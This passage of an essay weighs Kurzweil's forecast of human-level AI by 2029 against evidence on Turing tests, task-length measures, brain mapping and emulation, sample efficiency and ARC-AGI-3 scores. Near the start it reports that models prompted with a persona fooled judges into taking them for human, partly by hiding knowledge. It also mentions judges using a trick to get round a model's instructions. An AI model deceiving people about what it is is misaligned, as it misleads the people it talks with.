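| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was prompted to adopt a persona, judges took it for human more often than they did the real people. By the usual standard, it passed the Turing test four years before Kurzweil's deadline.

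The judges didn't press very hard, though. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre or used a known trick for getting round a model's instructions, but few tried either. Some judges who took ELIZA for a human reasoned that no AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a model with broad knowledge has to hide some of it to pass.

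A language model also passed in Finnish, according to *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), although the researchers had expected a smaller language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With a sample this small, judges with a true accuracy of 60% could easily have produced the same result.

None of this settles the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. The bet's rules, which Kurzweil helped write, give each judge two hours with every candidate, while the judges in 2025 had five minutes to split between two candidates. A model posing as a teenager who answers in five words can get through a short chat, but over two hours a judge could ask it to explain a joke, argue about a film and return to something it said earlier. For Kurzweil to win, a model would have to pass under those rules, which today's models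 might be able to do.

### Longer tasks and later dates

AI Impacts found that the dispute over Allen's argument lacked a measure of AI progress, and a fairly good one now exists. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at 16 hours or more. METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable values above 16 hours.

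Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours takes about eight doublings. Three years passed between GPT-4's release and METR's test of Mythos Preview, so each doubling took about four and a half months. This looks much more like a steady exponential than the irregular progress that Allen and Greaves expected. However, an employer could not leave a system alone for two days if it succeeds only half the time. The tasks are also mostly programming and similar work that a computer can grade, which is the easiest kind for companies to train on.

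Allen and Greaves's example of what AI lacked was the ability to infer that a tightrope walker has good balance. Language models can now do this easily.

Kurzweil hasn't changed his date. At a conference in San Francisco in April 2026, he said that artificial general intelligence might be a vague term but would certainly exist by 2029, as Lee Bo-hee (이보희, 2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun. The vagueness makes this forecast easier to defend than the wager, which has rules.

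Other forecasters are much more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability that it will is 80%, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (half of 80%). The institute defined AGI as better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a machine as good as an average lawyer, accountant and programmer would not qualify. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, whose median was 2040, were asked about a machine that only had to match a typical person in most professions. The later date therefore doesn't show that experts have become more pessimistic. The institute has also said that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

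On this definition, Allen and Greaves's conclusion is still in fairly good shape. If the chance by 2050 is about 40%, the chance by 2045 is lower, and the median expert would also bet against 2045. Their conclusion looks much worse on an easier definition, such as the one Legg uses when he gives a 50% chance by 2028. Allen and Greaves also believed that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether a singularity was near. The institute's experts give only about a one in five chance that the century will end without AGI. Allen and Greaves could still be right, because AGI isn't the same thing as a singularity, but they'd have to explain why decades of human-level machines hadn't settled the question.

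### What the brain projects delivered

Henry Markram said in a 2009 talk that it would be possible to build a human brain in a computer within ten years. *Prediction is difficult, especially about the future* describes how the European Union announced a billion euros early in 2013 for his Human Brain Project, which was to develop a large-scale model of the brain along with brain-inspired computers and robots. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter attacking the project's narrow aims and its management, and Markram soon lost control of it. The project spent about 600 million euros and produced detailed atlases of the human brain, a shared collection of data and software, and models that doctors are testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery. But when it ended in September 2023, six months after GPT-4's release, it had not produced a working simulation of a human brain.

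The project was the closest thing to a direct test of Kurzweil's route, and it had more money than almost any previous brain research. Its failure to simulate a brain supports the people who had called the plan premature, though the project could still count as useful science that its founder had oversold.

Brain mapping has gone much better. In 2024 a large collaboration published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, the work took six years and involved hundreds of scientists, along with volunteers around the world who checked the computer's tracing. In 2025 another consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Its researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse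 watched videos. Francis Crick wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons, because this was impossible. Researchers have now mapped the wiring and recorded much of the firing, which shows that skeptics of brain science can be wrong too, although the sample is only about a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest survey of the field, estimates that the amount of data researchers can record from neurons, counting both the number of neurons and how often they are sampled, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. That is far slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil had counted on. No method yet captures every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species.

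Costs have also fallen. By the same account, reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original roundworm project and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that price, reconstructing the human brain's roughly 100 billion neurons would cost $10 trillion, and human neurons are far larger and harder to trace than those of a larval zebrafish. For a more realistic estimate, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust projection for mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people correct the computer's mistakes would then cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

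Understanding of the brain has lagged behind all of this, as Linden said it would. The Sociable's *Dystopian mind-reading, brain control tech is not imminent* (2026) reports that, according to Stanford's Emerging Technology Review for 2026, the theory of how neural circuits work still covers only a few areas of the brain. Kurzweil predicted that scientists would understand all of them by 2025. He was wrong by a wide margin, and of the forecasts whose dates have passed, this one bears most directly on the argument.

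Nobody has yet found a unit for measuring understanding of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say that even the narrower field of brain emulation lacks standard criteria for success. The record shows that Linden was right that more data would not quickly bring understanding, but without a unit, nobody can tell whether understanding grew linearly.

Kurzweil's other biological forecasts have also fared poorly. He expected nanobots to be scanning brains from the inside by the late 2020s, but nobody has built a robot that can travel through a person's capillaries and do this. According to Lee's article, Kurzweil predicted in 2016 that from about 2029, medicine would add a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, partly with the help of nanobots. In April 2026 he put the date at 2032, a slip of three years in a decade, though he hasn't changed his date for human-level AI in a quarter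 of a century. He now expects brains and AI to merge in the early 2030s, and AI to enter the brain without surgery later in that decade.

### The fruit fly "upload" of 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal". If he was right, engineers had copied an animal's mind from a map of its brain, which Allen and Greaves had thought would be very hard.

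The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The fly works in a loop:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in a model of the fly's brain.
2. The computer works out how activity spreads through the model's roughly 140,000 neurons, using the connections in the published map. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total if nothing more arrives, and fires if the total gets high enough.
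3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, such as two that are involved in turning, and converts it into instructions for the body.
4. Separate controllers, which training has taught to imitate a real fly's walk, move the virtual body's joints. This changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again 15 milliseconds later.

The map of the brain affects when the simulated fly turns, feeds or cleans itself, but its lifelike walking comes from the trained controllers. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from its brain, and Eon used only a handful. Its engineers set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. They describe the activity in the simulated fly's visual system as "somewhat 'decorative'", because it hardly influences what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing from the simulation.

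Neuroscientists objected almost at once. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that they asked how the brain could control the body without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes a map that joins an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord, so data for such a model now exist. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that supports brain emulation, complained that viral posts were bypassing scientific rigour and called for agreed definitions and tests of success.

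One criticism came from an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington. They connected a simulation of the roundworm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body, then trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The combination, which they named *The digital sphinx*, learned to walk, although a roundworm has no legs. A realistic walk is therefore very weak evidence that the simulated brain controlling it is a faithful copy.

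Brunton's experiment doesn't exactly match Eon's method, because training set the links between neurons and movements in the sphinx, while Eon says it set its own by hand. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* for the journal eLife pointed out that Eon had published no paper or code, so Brunton's team had to refute "an undefined target". The reviewers also objected that the team hadn't replaced the worm's wiring with random connections, which would have shown whether the wiring mattered. They added that since worms crawl by bending rhythmically, training might have found a rhythm in the worm's circuits that was useful for walking.

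The burden of proof lies with anyone who claims to have copied an animal. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who works on connectome models at the Janelia Research Campus, suggested that any random network might make Eon's simulated fly walk. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, also worked on the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, and his brain model showed that wiring alone can account for a surprising amount of how a fly feeds and grooms. But he told the same reporter that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

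### Credit for the right date and the wrong reason

If human-level AI arrives by 2029, by some reasonable test, Kurzweil would have predicted the date decades in advance but still been wrong that scientists would get there by explaining the brain. How much credit he would deserve is an open question.

In an example with invented numbers, a reader in 2005 thinks there is a 10% chance that reverse-engineering the brain will produce human-level AI by 2029, and a 20% chance that another approach will if that fails. Her total is 10% + 90% × 20%, or 28%. If Linden and Novella then convince her that nobody will understand the brain in time, she should lower her estimate only to 20%, because their argument gives her no reason to doubt the other approaches. If human-level AI still arrives by 2029, it will have come from one of those approaches, and Kurzweil will deserve credit only for whatever reasons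 he gave to believe in them.

Kurzweil's strongest and most carefully documented argument was that computing would keep getting cheaper, and deep learning turned out to need a great deal of it. A reader who relied only on his hardware chapters would have correctly expected machines to become far more capable in the 2020s. On this defence of his forecast, computing was the real driver of progress, and brain science was only his guess about how people would use the computing.

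Kurzweil wrote that hardware wasn't sufficient. He needed a separate reason to think the software would be ready by 2029, and his reason was that studying the brain would provide it. His curve also measured how much computing $1,000 would buy. According to Epoch AI, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the computing power a dollar buys has roughly doubled every two and a half years, or about 30% a year. Most of the growth therefore came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Kurzweil could reply that they spent the money because cheap computing had made AI worth investing in. That is plausible, but he didn't make that calculation, and it doesn't point to a particular year.

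The precise date on which computers match the brain also depends on his estimate of the brain's speed. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which would move the date by ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year and 25 years at the slower rate. Many people have also published dates, and some of these, such as Good's 1993, passed long ago. With enough forecasters, somebody's date was bound to look accurate in 2026, and we hear far more about that person than about the others.

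Luck can't explain all of it, however. Kurzweil expected much faster progress in AI than nearly everyone polled at the Dartmouth conference in 2006, and so far his view looks better than theirs. He also correctly expected the machine to acquire its knowledge by reading human literature and the web. He deserves credit for expecting such progress in the 2020s, but not much for the exact year and none for the plan to get the software from the brain. Legg arguably deserves more, since he reached a similar date without relying on a theory of the cortex.

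The critics should be judged by the same standard. Linden and Novella wrote mainly about the brain, and their claims have held up for the reasons they gave. Being right about the brain doesn't make them authorities on AI, but it would be unfair to blame them for missing deep learning, because they were writing about nanobots, uploading and the pace of neuroscience.

Allen and Greaves, by contrast, went on to draw a conclusion about AI. Being right about neuroscience doesn't support that conclusion, just as Kurzweil's curves don't support his forecasts about the brain. They also needed AI research to be slow, and they based that claim on the complexity brake. Suppose there is still no human-level AI in 2045 because companies ran short of electricity or governments stopped the largest training runs. Allen and Greaves would then be right about the date for the wrong reason, as Kurzweil might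 be in 2029. They would deserve full credit only if progress stalled because nobody understood thinking well enough to continue.

### Why emulation still depends on brain science

Deep learning has let engineers build capable machines without understanding the brain. Copying a particular person's brain would still require studying that brain, because the uploaded person would need her own memories and habits, which other people's text doesn't contain.

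Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on a woman's diary. It could write very much like her, but if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down, it would probably invent something plausible. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Max Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute that language models are in a sense brain simulators, while emulation means replicating the architecture that produced the behaviour.

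By the same group's account, clusters of graphics chips have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with very simplified neurons. Modellers are now held back less by hardware than by a lack of data on how the brain's parts behave, which Allen and Greaves had warned about. Inferring a neuron's function from its shape and connections is still an unsolved problem. Maps of the wiring also mostly leave out the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires, and nobody knows which of these details an emulation could do without.

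Recording more activity doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a signal passes through two synapses in a row, and a recording shows only that together they multiply it by six. Their strengths could be two and three, or one and six. An experimenter could find out by changing one of them, but would have to do this across the entire brain while the animal was alive, because mapping the wiring in this detail requires slicing the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings to cover only a small part of larger brains for the foreseeable future. Cannon and Hanson may be right that we could copy a brain without understanding it as a whole, but we would still need to make these measurements.

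Deep learning programs trace neurons through images of brain slices, which is a large part of why reconstruction has become so much cheaper. Jain and Lichtman, in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping and simulating brains, and even to change what scientists mean by "understanding" one. Kurzweil expected the reverse, that knowledge of the brain would produce AI. If machines eventually become good enough to do neuroscience by themselves, uploading might follow quickly, but it would come too late to help build human-level AI.

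Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute think it will take another 10 to 15 years to map a mouse's brain as completely as the fly's, so they would finish at about the time Kurzweil expected people to be uploaded.

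## Whether the remaining gaps call for brain science

A narrower version of the brain-understanding objection has survived deep learning. Its proponents accept that engineers have built capable machines without understanding the brain, but argue that these machines still lack something brains have, and that brain science is the way to get it. These are separate claims, and people who show that there is a gap often take the remedy for granted. Machines might learn worse than people for reasons that only neuroscientists can discover, for reasons that engineers will work out by themselves, or because nobody has yet built a big enough machine.

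### What a child hears

The most familiar gap is in sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Patel finds a wider gap with newer models in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person who takes in 2,000 words an hour reaches about 200 million by adulthood. Companies train their best models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as much.

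The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much of this difference better methods can remove. Entrants train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words; the larger limit is about what a child has heard by age 13. They can use almost any network design and training method, but since 2025 the rules have limited them to about ten passes through the data. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that no child hears the same sentences dozens or hundreds of times, and that unlimited repetition favours teams with more computers.

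The usual grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is correct, such as "The dogs near the gate bark", and the other has one mistake, such as "barks" for "bark". A model gets the pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared the winners of the first three challenges with several related models. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, did best, scoring 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%, and the combined judgment of a group of adults scores 96%. So on this test, a model trained on roughly as many words as a child hears comes fairly close to a single adult.

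The models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling is tired" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first "is" would say "Is the boy who smiling is tired?" Children have an adult's command of grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues report that a standard GPT-2 network trained on that many words did barely better than chance at forming questions, and no better than when it was trained on 10 million. GPT-2 is weaker than GPT-BERT on BLiMP, so these results may overstate the gap. But even GPT-BERT has the advantage of reading its data several times.

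The challenge also provides some evidence about the remedy, because many entrants borrowed ideas from research on children. The most popular idea, starting with easy text and moving on to harder text, mostly failed to help, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The one exception was a Cambridge team's method, which improved learning in several languages by hiding words for the model to guess, starting with nouns and verbs and adding other parts of speech later. Training on the kind of speech that children hear has made no consistent difference. In one comparison, networks trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as networks trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text.

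New network designs and training objectives from engineers have helped more than ideas from child development. GPT-BERT, for example, is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that the winning models in the first challenge beat Llama 2, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens, on the organizers' own evaluation. They did better only in grammar and simple comprehension, and Llama 2 contains far more knowledge about the world. These results don't show that a discovery about neurons would fail, because hardly anyone in the challenge has tried one.

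### Where the difference might come from

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay posted on LessWrong in June 2026, attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons and known engineering choices. For example, a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A network that starts from random weights has to learn all of that from driving data.

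A 2018 experiment shows how much people rely on what they already know. Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the look of a simple video game, but not its rules, so that players could no longer recognize ladders, enemies or platforms. People finished the original game in under two minutes but took more than 20 minutes to finish the disguised one, and many ended up memorizing moves.

The essay also describes methods that learn more from each experience. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system, learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play how Minecraft responds to a player's actions, then practised inside its own simulation of the game. It learned to collect diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions, without playing the real game during training, and did better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. EfficientZero V2 beat the human benchmark on average across a set of Atari games after the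 equivalent of two hours' play per game, though it still did badly at some games with rare rewards. Engineers could develop these methods within machine learning, without finding out how a brain imagines the future.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, replied in the comments that imagined practice should count as practice. If a chess program needs 40 million practice games, he wants to count them all, even if the program simulated all but 100 of them internally. He added that nobody can take a general learning program, let it watch videos, read books and explore virtual worlds for the equivalent of 18 years, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author agreed that engineers still lack a few algorithmic ideas, but doubted that these would look very exotic. So a gap remains even in a fair comparison, and the two disagree mostly about how large it is and how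 strange the solution will be.

Brains might also need less data because they are bigger. A human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Claude Mythos, if one synapse counts as one parameter. Larger networks do need less data, and Chinchilla's scaling formula can be used to estimate how much less. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's limited size adds about 0.081 to its loss and its limited data adds about 0.075. An infinitely large network would remove the 0.081, so engineers could reduce the data until it alone added 0.156, without changing the total loss. That would take about 190 billion tokens, which is a seventh of what DeepMind used but still nearly a thousand times what a person takes in.

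Patel makes the same argument with a saving of about tenfold, and concludes that people must be on a different curve. The formula comes from networks far smaller than a brain, so there is little reason to trust it far outside that range. But anyone who expects size alone to close the gap must also expect the formula to fail.

Evolution doesn't obviously explain the gap either. Patel notes that the genome is far too small to store the weights of a large model, so children can't inherit a trained network, though evolution could have given them good settings and objectives for learning. People also still learn efficiently as adults. An educated adult doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. To train a model in a single professional skill, companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, and the model may attempt each practice problem hundreds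 or thousands of times.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that everything children see, hear and touch may contain as much information as a language model's training text. Byrnes and Patel both answer that people born blind receive far less of this information and are just as intelligent. This is a strong reply to the idea that the quantity of information explains the gap, but a weaker one to the idea that children need some experience of acting on the world, since blind children have plenty of that.

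Even if the difference in efficiency is real, it may not prevent human-level AI. Patel himself points out that a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of conversations, so very wasteful training can still be worth the money. The difference matters most where data is scarce, as in a new field of research or a job that changes every week.

### ARC-AGI-3 and learning on the spot

A model can need an enormous amount of training and still learn quickly afterwards. Language models can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example, without a change to their weights. Models trained on about as many words as a child hears mostly can't do this. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits this requires form only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens.

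ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games, is the most demanding test of this kind of learning. The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public before the launch and found that people could solve every game. Scores depend on whether a player finishes and on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

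In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) said that success on the upcoming ARC-AGI-3 benchmark would require new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March, the best score from a leading model was 0.50%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described it as the only benchmark of general agentic intelligence that, to its makers' knowledge, AI had not yet mastered. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

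Astra's much better-known score of 99.9% isn't comparable with the 0.50%. The two September scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. With the foundation's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it decides to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories so that they still fit.

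These features can greatly raise a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it moves. With the effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the same features greatly raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness. That comparison mixes improvements in the model and in its memory software.

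The Standard harness is the right choice for comparing models with one another, but it is less clear which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. A person playing one of these games also remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. On the other hand, the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness, and Astra still falls well short there.

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once the best models work out the rules of a game, they tend to need about as few actions as people do. The foundation had expected that even when machines could finish the games, they would waste many actions and people would remain more efficient.

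This result closes one of the gaps that skeptics had good reason to emphasize, at least for small games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says that Astra isn't AGI and that the games lack the complexity of the real world. The result also doesn't show that training has become efficient. A model may need fewer moves than a person to learn a new game, but only after training on more text than a person could read in many thousands of lifetimes. OpenAI keeps most details of its training secret, so outsiders can't say exactly what raised the Standard score. The further rise to 99.9% came from better record-keeping, which is ordinary software engineering.

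### Learning on the job

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, says that no current AI can learn fully continuously, because its store of knowledge is fixed after training. A language model begins every conversation with the same weights, however many it has already had, whereas a new employee has stopped making most of their first-week mistakes by the tenth week.

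Engineers have found ways around this. A model can save notes and read them later, as Astra does between moves, and a company can train a new version every few months. Notes work well for lessons that someone can put into words, such as a customer's preferred date format, but badly for skills that people usually acquire without being able to explain them, such as judging whether a draft will please a particular editor. If the notes grow too long, the model also has to find the right one when it needs it.

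Training the weights continuously would be a more direct solution, but networks would then have to stop losing old skills as they learn new ones, which is the problem Sutton and Javed are working on. Encouragingly, the brain shows that a network can keep learning for decades, but ideas from neuroscience, such as the one behind elastic weight consolidation, have not yet solved the problem.

People disagree about whether AI needs continual learning. Dwarkesh Patel has cited its absence as a reason to expect slower progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, examines Patel's reasons in detail and finds many of them less worrying. According to Asterisk, many AI researchers think a large enough model might already know enough to do without continual learning. That could be true for tax law, which changes once a year. It is harder to believe for research on an unsolved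 problem, where a scientist has to build on what she learned last month. The dispute is also hard to settle because continual learning has no headline score like ARC-AGI-3's.

### Twenty watts

The brain's low energy use is perhaps its most quoted advantage, and the easiest to misuse. A brain runs on about 20 watts and a large data centre on hundreds of millions, but a data centre serves millions of people at once. A fair comparison must separate the energy used for learning from the energy used for performing tasks, and measure both systems on the same amount of work.

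Learning took GPT-4 far more energy than it takes a brain. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours in its first 18 years (158,000 hours). GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If a chip performs 10¹⁴ of these a second and draws a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, the training used about 56 million kilowatt-hours, enough to run about 18,000 brains from birth to adulthood. These assumptions are rough, but no reasonable change to them would make the training look energy-efficient by comparison. However, every copy of GPT-4 shares the result of that training, while each child has to learn from the beginning. Spread over 100 million users, the training energy comes to about half a kilowatt-hour each.

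Whether a model or a brain uses less energy to do a piece of work depends on the task. Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts and handles 50 conversations at once. Each conversation then uses 200 watts, ten times as much as a brain. If the model writes a 1,000-word letter in 27 seconds, it uses about 1.5 watt-hours, while the brain of a person who spends two hours on the letter uses 40. But if the model first writes 30 times as much text while reasoning about the letter, it uses slightly more energy than the person's brain.

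The price of a commercial model is a poor guide to its energy use. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000. ARC Prize calculates that the electricity for a human player's brain would cost 0.6 cents for a 90-minute session, but it paid players $115 a session. Astra's price covers chips, buildings and salaries as well as electricity, so it is more like the player's fee than the cost of powering the player's brain.

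Energy efficiency isn't part of what people usually mean by human-level AI, and a machine can be useful without it. Byrnes once estimated that a computer could be about 10,000 times less efficient than a brain before its electricity cost as much as a worker on the minimum wage. At ARC Prize's price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that computer's electricity would cost $40 an hour. To match a wage of $16, it could still be roughly 4,000 times less efficient than a brain.

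Brain research might well help reduce AI's energy use. Quanta Magazine reports that many computational neuroscientists expect strategies from biology to make artificial networks more efficient. One possibility is chips that copy the brain's brief electrical pulses. The savings would matter a great deal to companies that pay for the electricity and to anyone building battery-powered robots. But the brain-understanding objection was about whether anyone could build human-level AI at all, not how efficiently it would run.

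### Robots and cars

Machines seem to fall furthest short of people in robotics, which also provides the best evidence that the missing part is the software. Patel observes that a person can learn within hours to operate almost any humanoid robot or robot arm by remote control. The motors and joints are therefore good enough for a great deal of useful work when a human brain controls them. Companies have recorded millions of hours of people operating robots this way, but robots trained on these recordings still can't be relied on for complicated, open-ended jobs.

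Patel considers driving a similar case. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn, and Patel estimates that even the teenager's previous 16 years of experience provide 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Waymo's cars have now driven about 200 million miles without a driver.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes self-driving cars' need for so much training data to the small size of their networks, which have to run on a computer inside the car. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, which is several thousand times fewer than the synapses in the driver's brain. A small network can make up for its size only by training on far more data. If this is right, better onboard computers would help more than better neuroscience. The essay gives a chance of about 60%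 that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving, though nobody has tried it.

Human-level AI concerns intellectual tasks, so a machine could qualify without being able to fold a shirt. Still, robotics may be the hardest gap to close the way engineers closed the gap in language. For language, they could use trillions of words that people had already written on the web for other purposes, but no comparable record exists of what people's hands feel and do.

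### Three lessons from the brain

Some researchers do think that brain science is the way forward, but they draw different lessons from it.

In a 2019 paper, "A critique of pure learning", Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour is innate and doesn't come from clever learning. Spiders hunt and foals stand up soon after birth because their genomes encode the necessary wiring. Since the genome can't list every connection, Zador thinks it must contain compact rules for wiring a brain. He wants AI researchers to look for such rules, because a network that starts with the right structure has less to learn. The 2022 NeuroAI paper he wrote with 26 colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to move and behave as well as the real one. This is a sensible test of his idea, because animals' bodily skills are the hardest for machines to reproduce and have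 been evolving the longest.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded Numenta, focuses on the cortex, which he believes consists of many thousands of similar columns. In his theory, each column learns its own model of objects by tracking where the body's sensors are as they move, and the columns then use something like a vote to settle what the person is looking at or touching. He thinks truly intelligent machines will have to learn in the same way. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, is building a system on these principles, but the system has not yet shown abilities that rival those of language models.

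In Asterisk, Marblestone says modern AI researchers have largely mastered network architecture and learning rules but have hardly explored training signals, the scores that measure how well a network is doing. A language model is mostly trained on one simple score at a time. Drawing on Byrnes, he divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a mostly innate steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part rewards an animal for things like warmth, play, exploration and company, and these rewards lead it to learn what its species needs to know.

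He offers some evidence for this division. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a surprisingly large share of its cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where evolution would have had to build in many different signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to a different compartment of a learning centre. In young songbirds, some dopamine neurons respond according to how closely a note matches an older bird's song. But as Marblestone says, nobody has validated the details of the theory, and doing so would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

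The old objection to early dates would be strong again if human-level AI depended on the results of those projects, but it isn't clear that rewards explain the gap in sample efficiency. Engineers have already added a reward for novelty to game-playing programs, and it helped one of them, Agent57, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Byrnes himself doubts that rewards account for most of the gap and thinks the main difference is an undiscovered learning algorithm.

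Zador, Hawkins and Marblestone could all be partly right. For example, innate structure might lie mostly in the steering part of the brain, while the cortex learns. But their disagreement is a problem for the view that engineers should simply ask neuroscientists what is missing. These three would suggest three different projects, and an engineer would have to build something to find out which was worth doing.

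Demis Hassabis, who in 2017 made one of the strongest cases for learning from the brain, now puts less weight on that approach. In interviews since 2025, he has said that companies should scale up existing methods as far as they can, and that human-level AI may also take one or two more breakthroughs. He names continual learning and long-term planning among the missing abilities. He still uses the brain as the standard for what a general intelligence should be able to do, but he doesn't say that building one requires progress in neuroscience.

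### Finding the algorithm without explaining the brain

Byrnes agrees with the skeptics that language models lack something fundamental, and he has spent years reading neuroscience to find out what it is. But he rejects the idea that anyone must understand the whole brain before building AGI, and explained why in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020).

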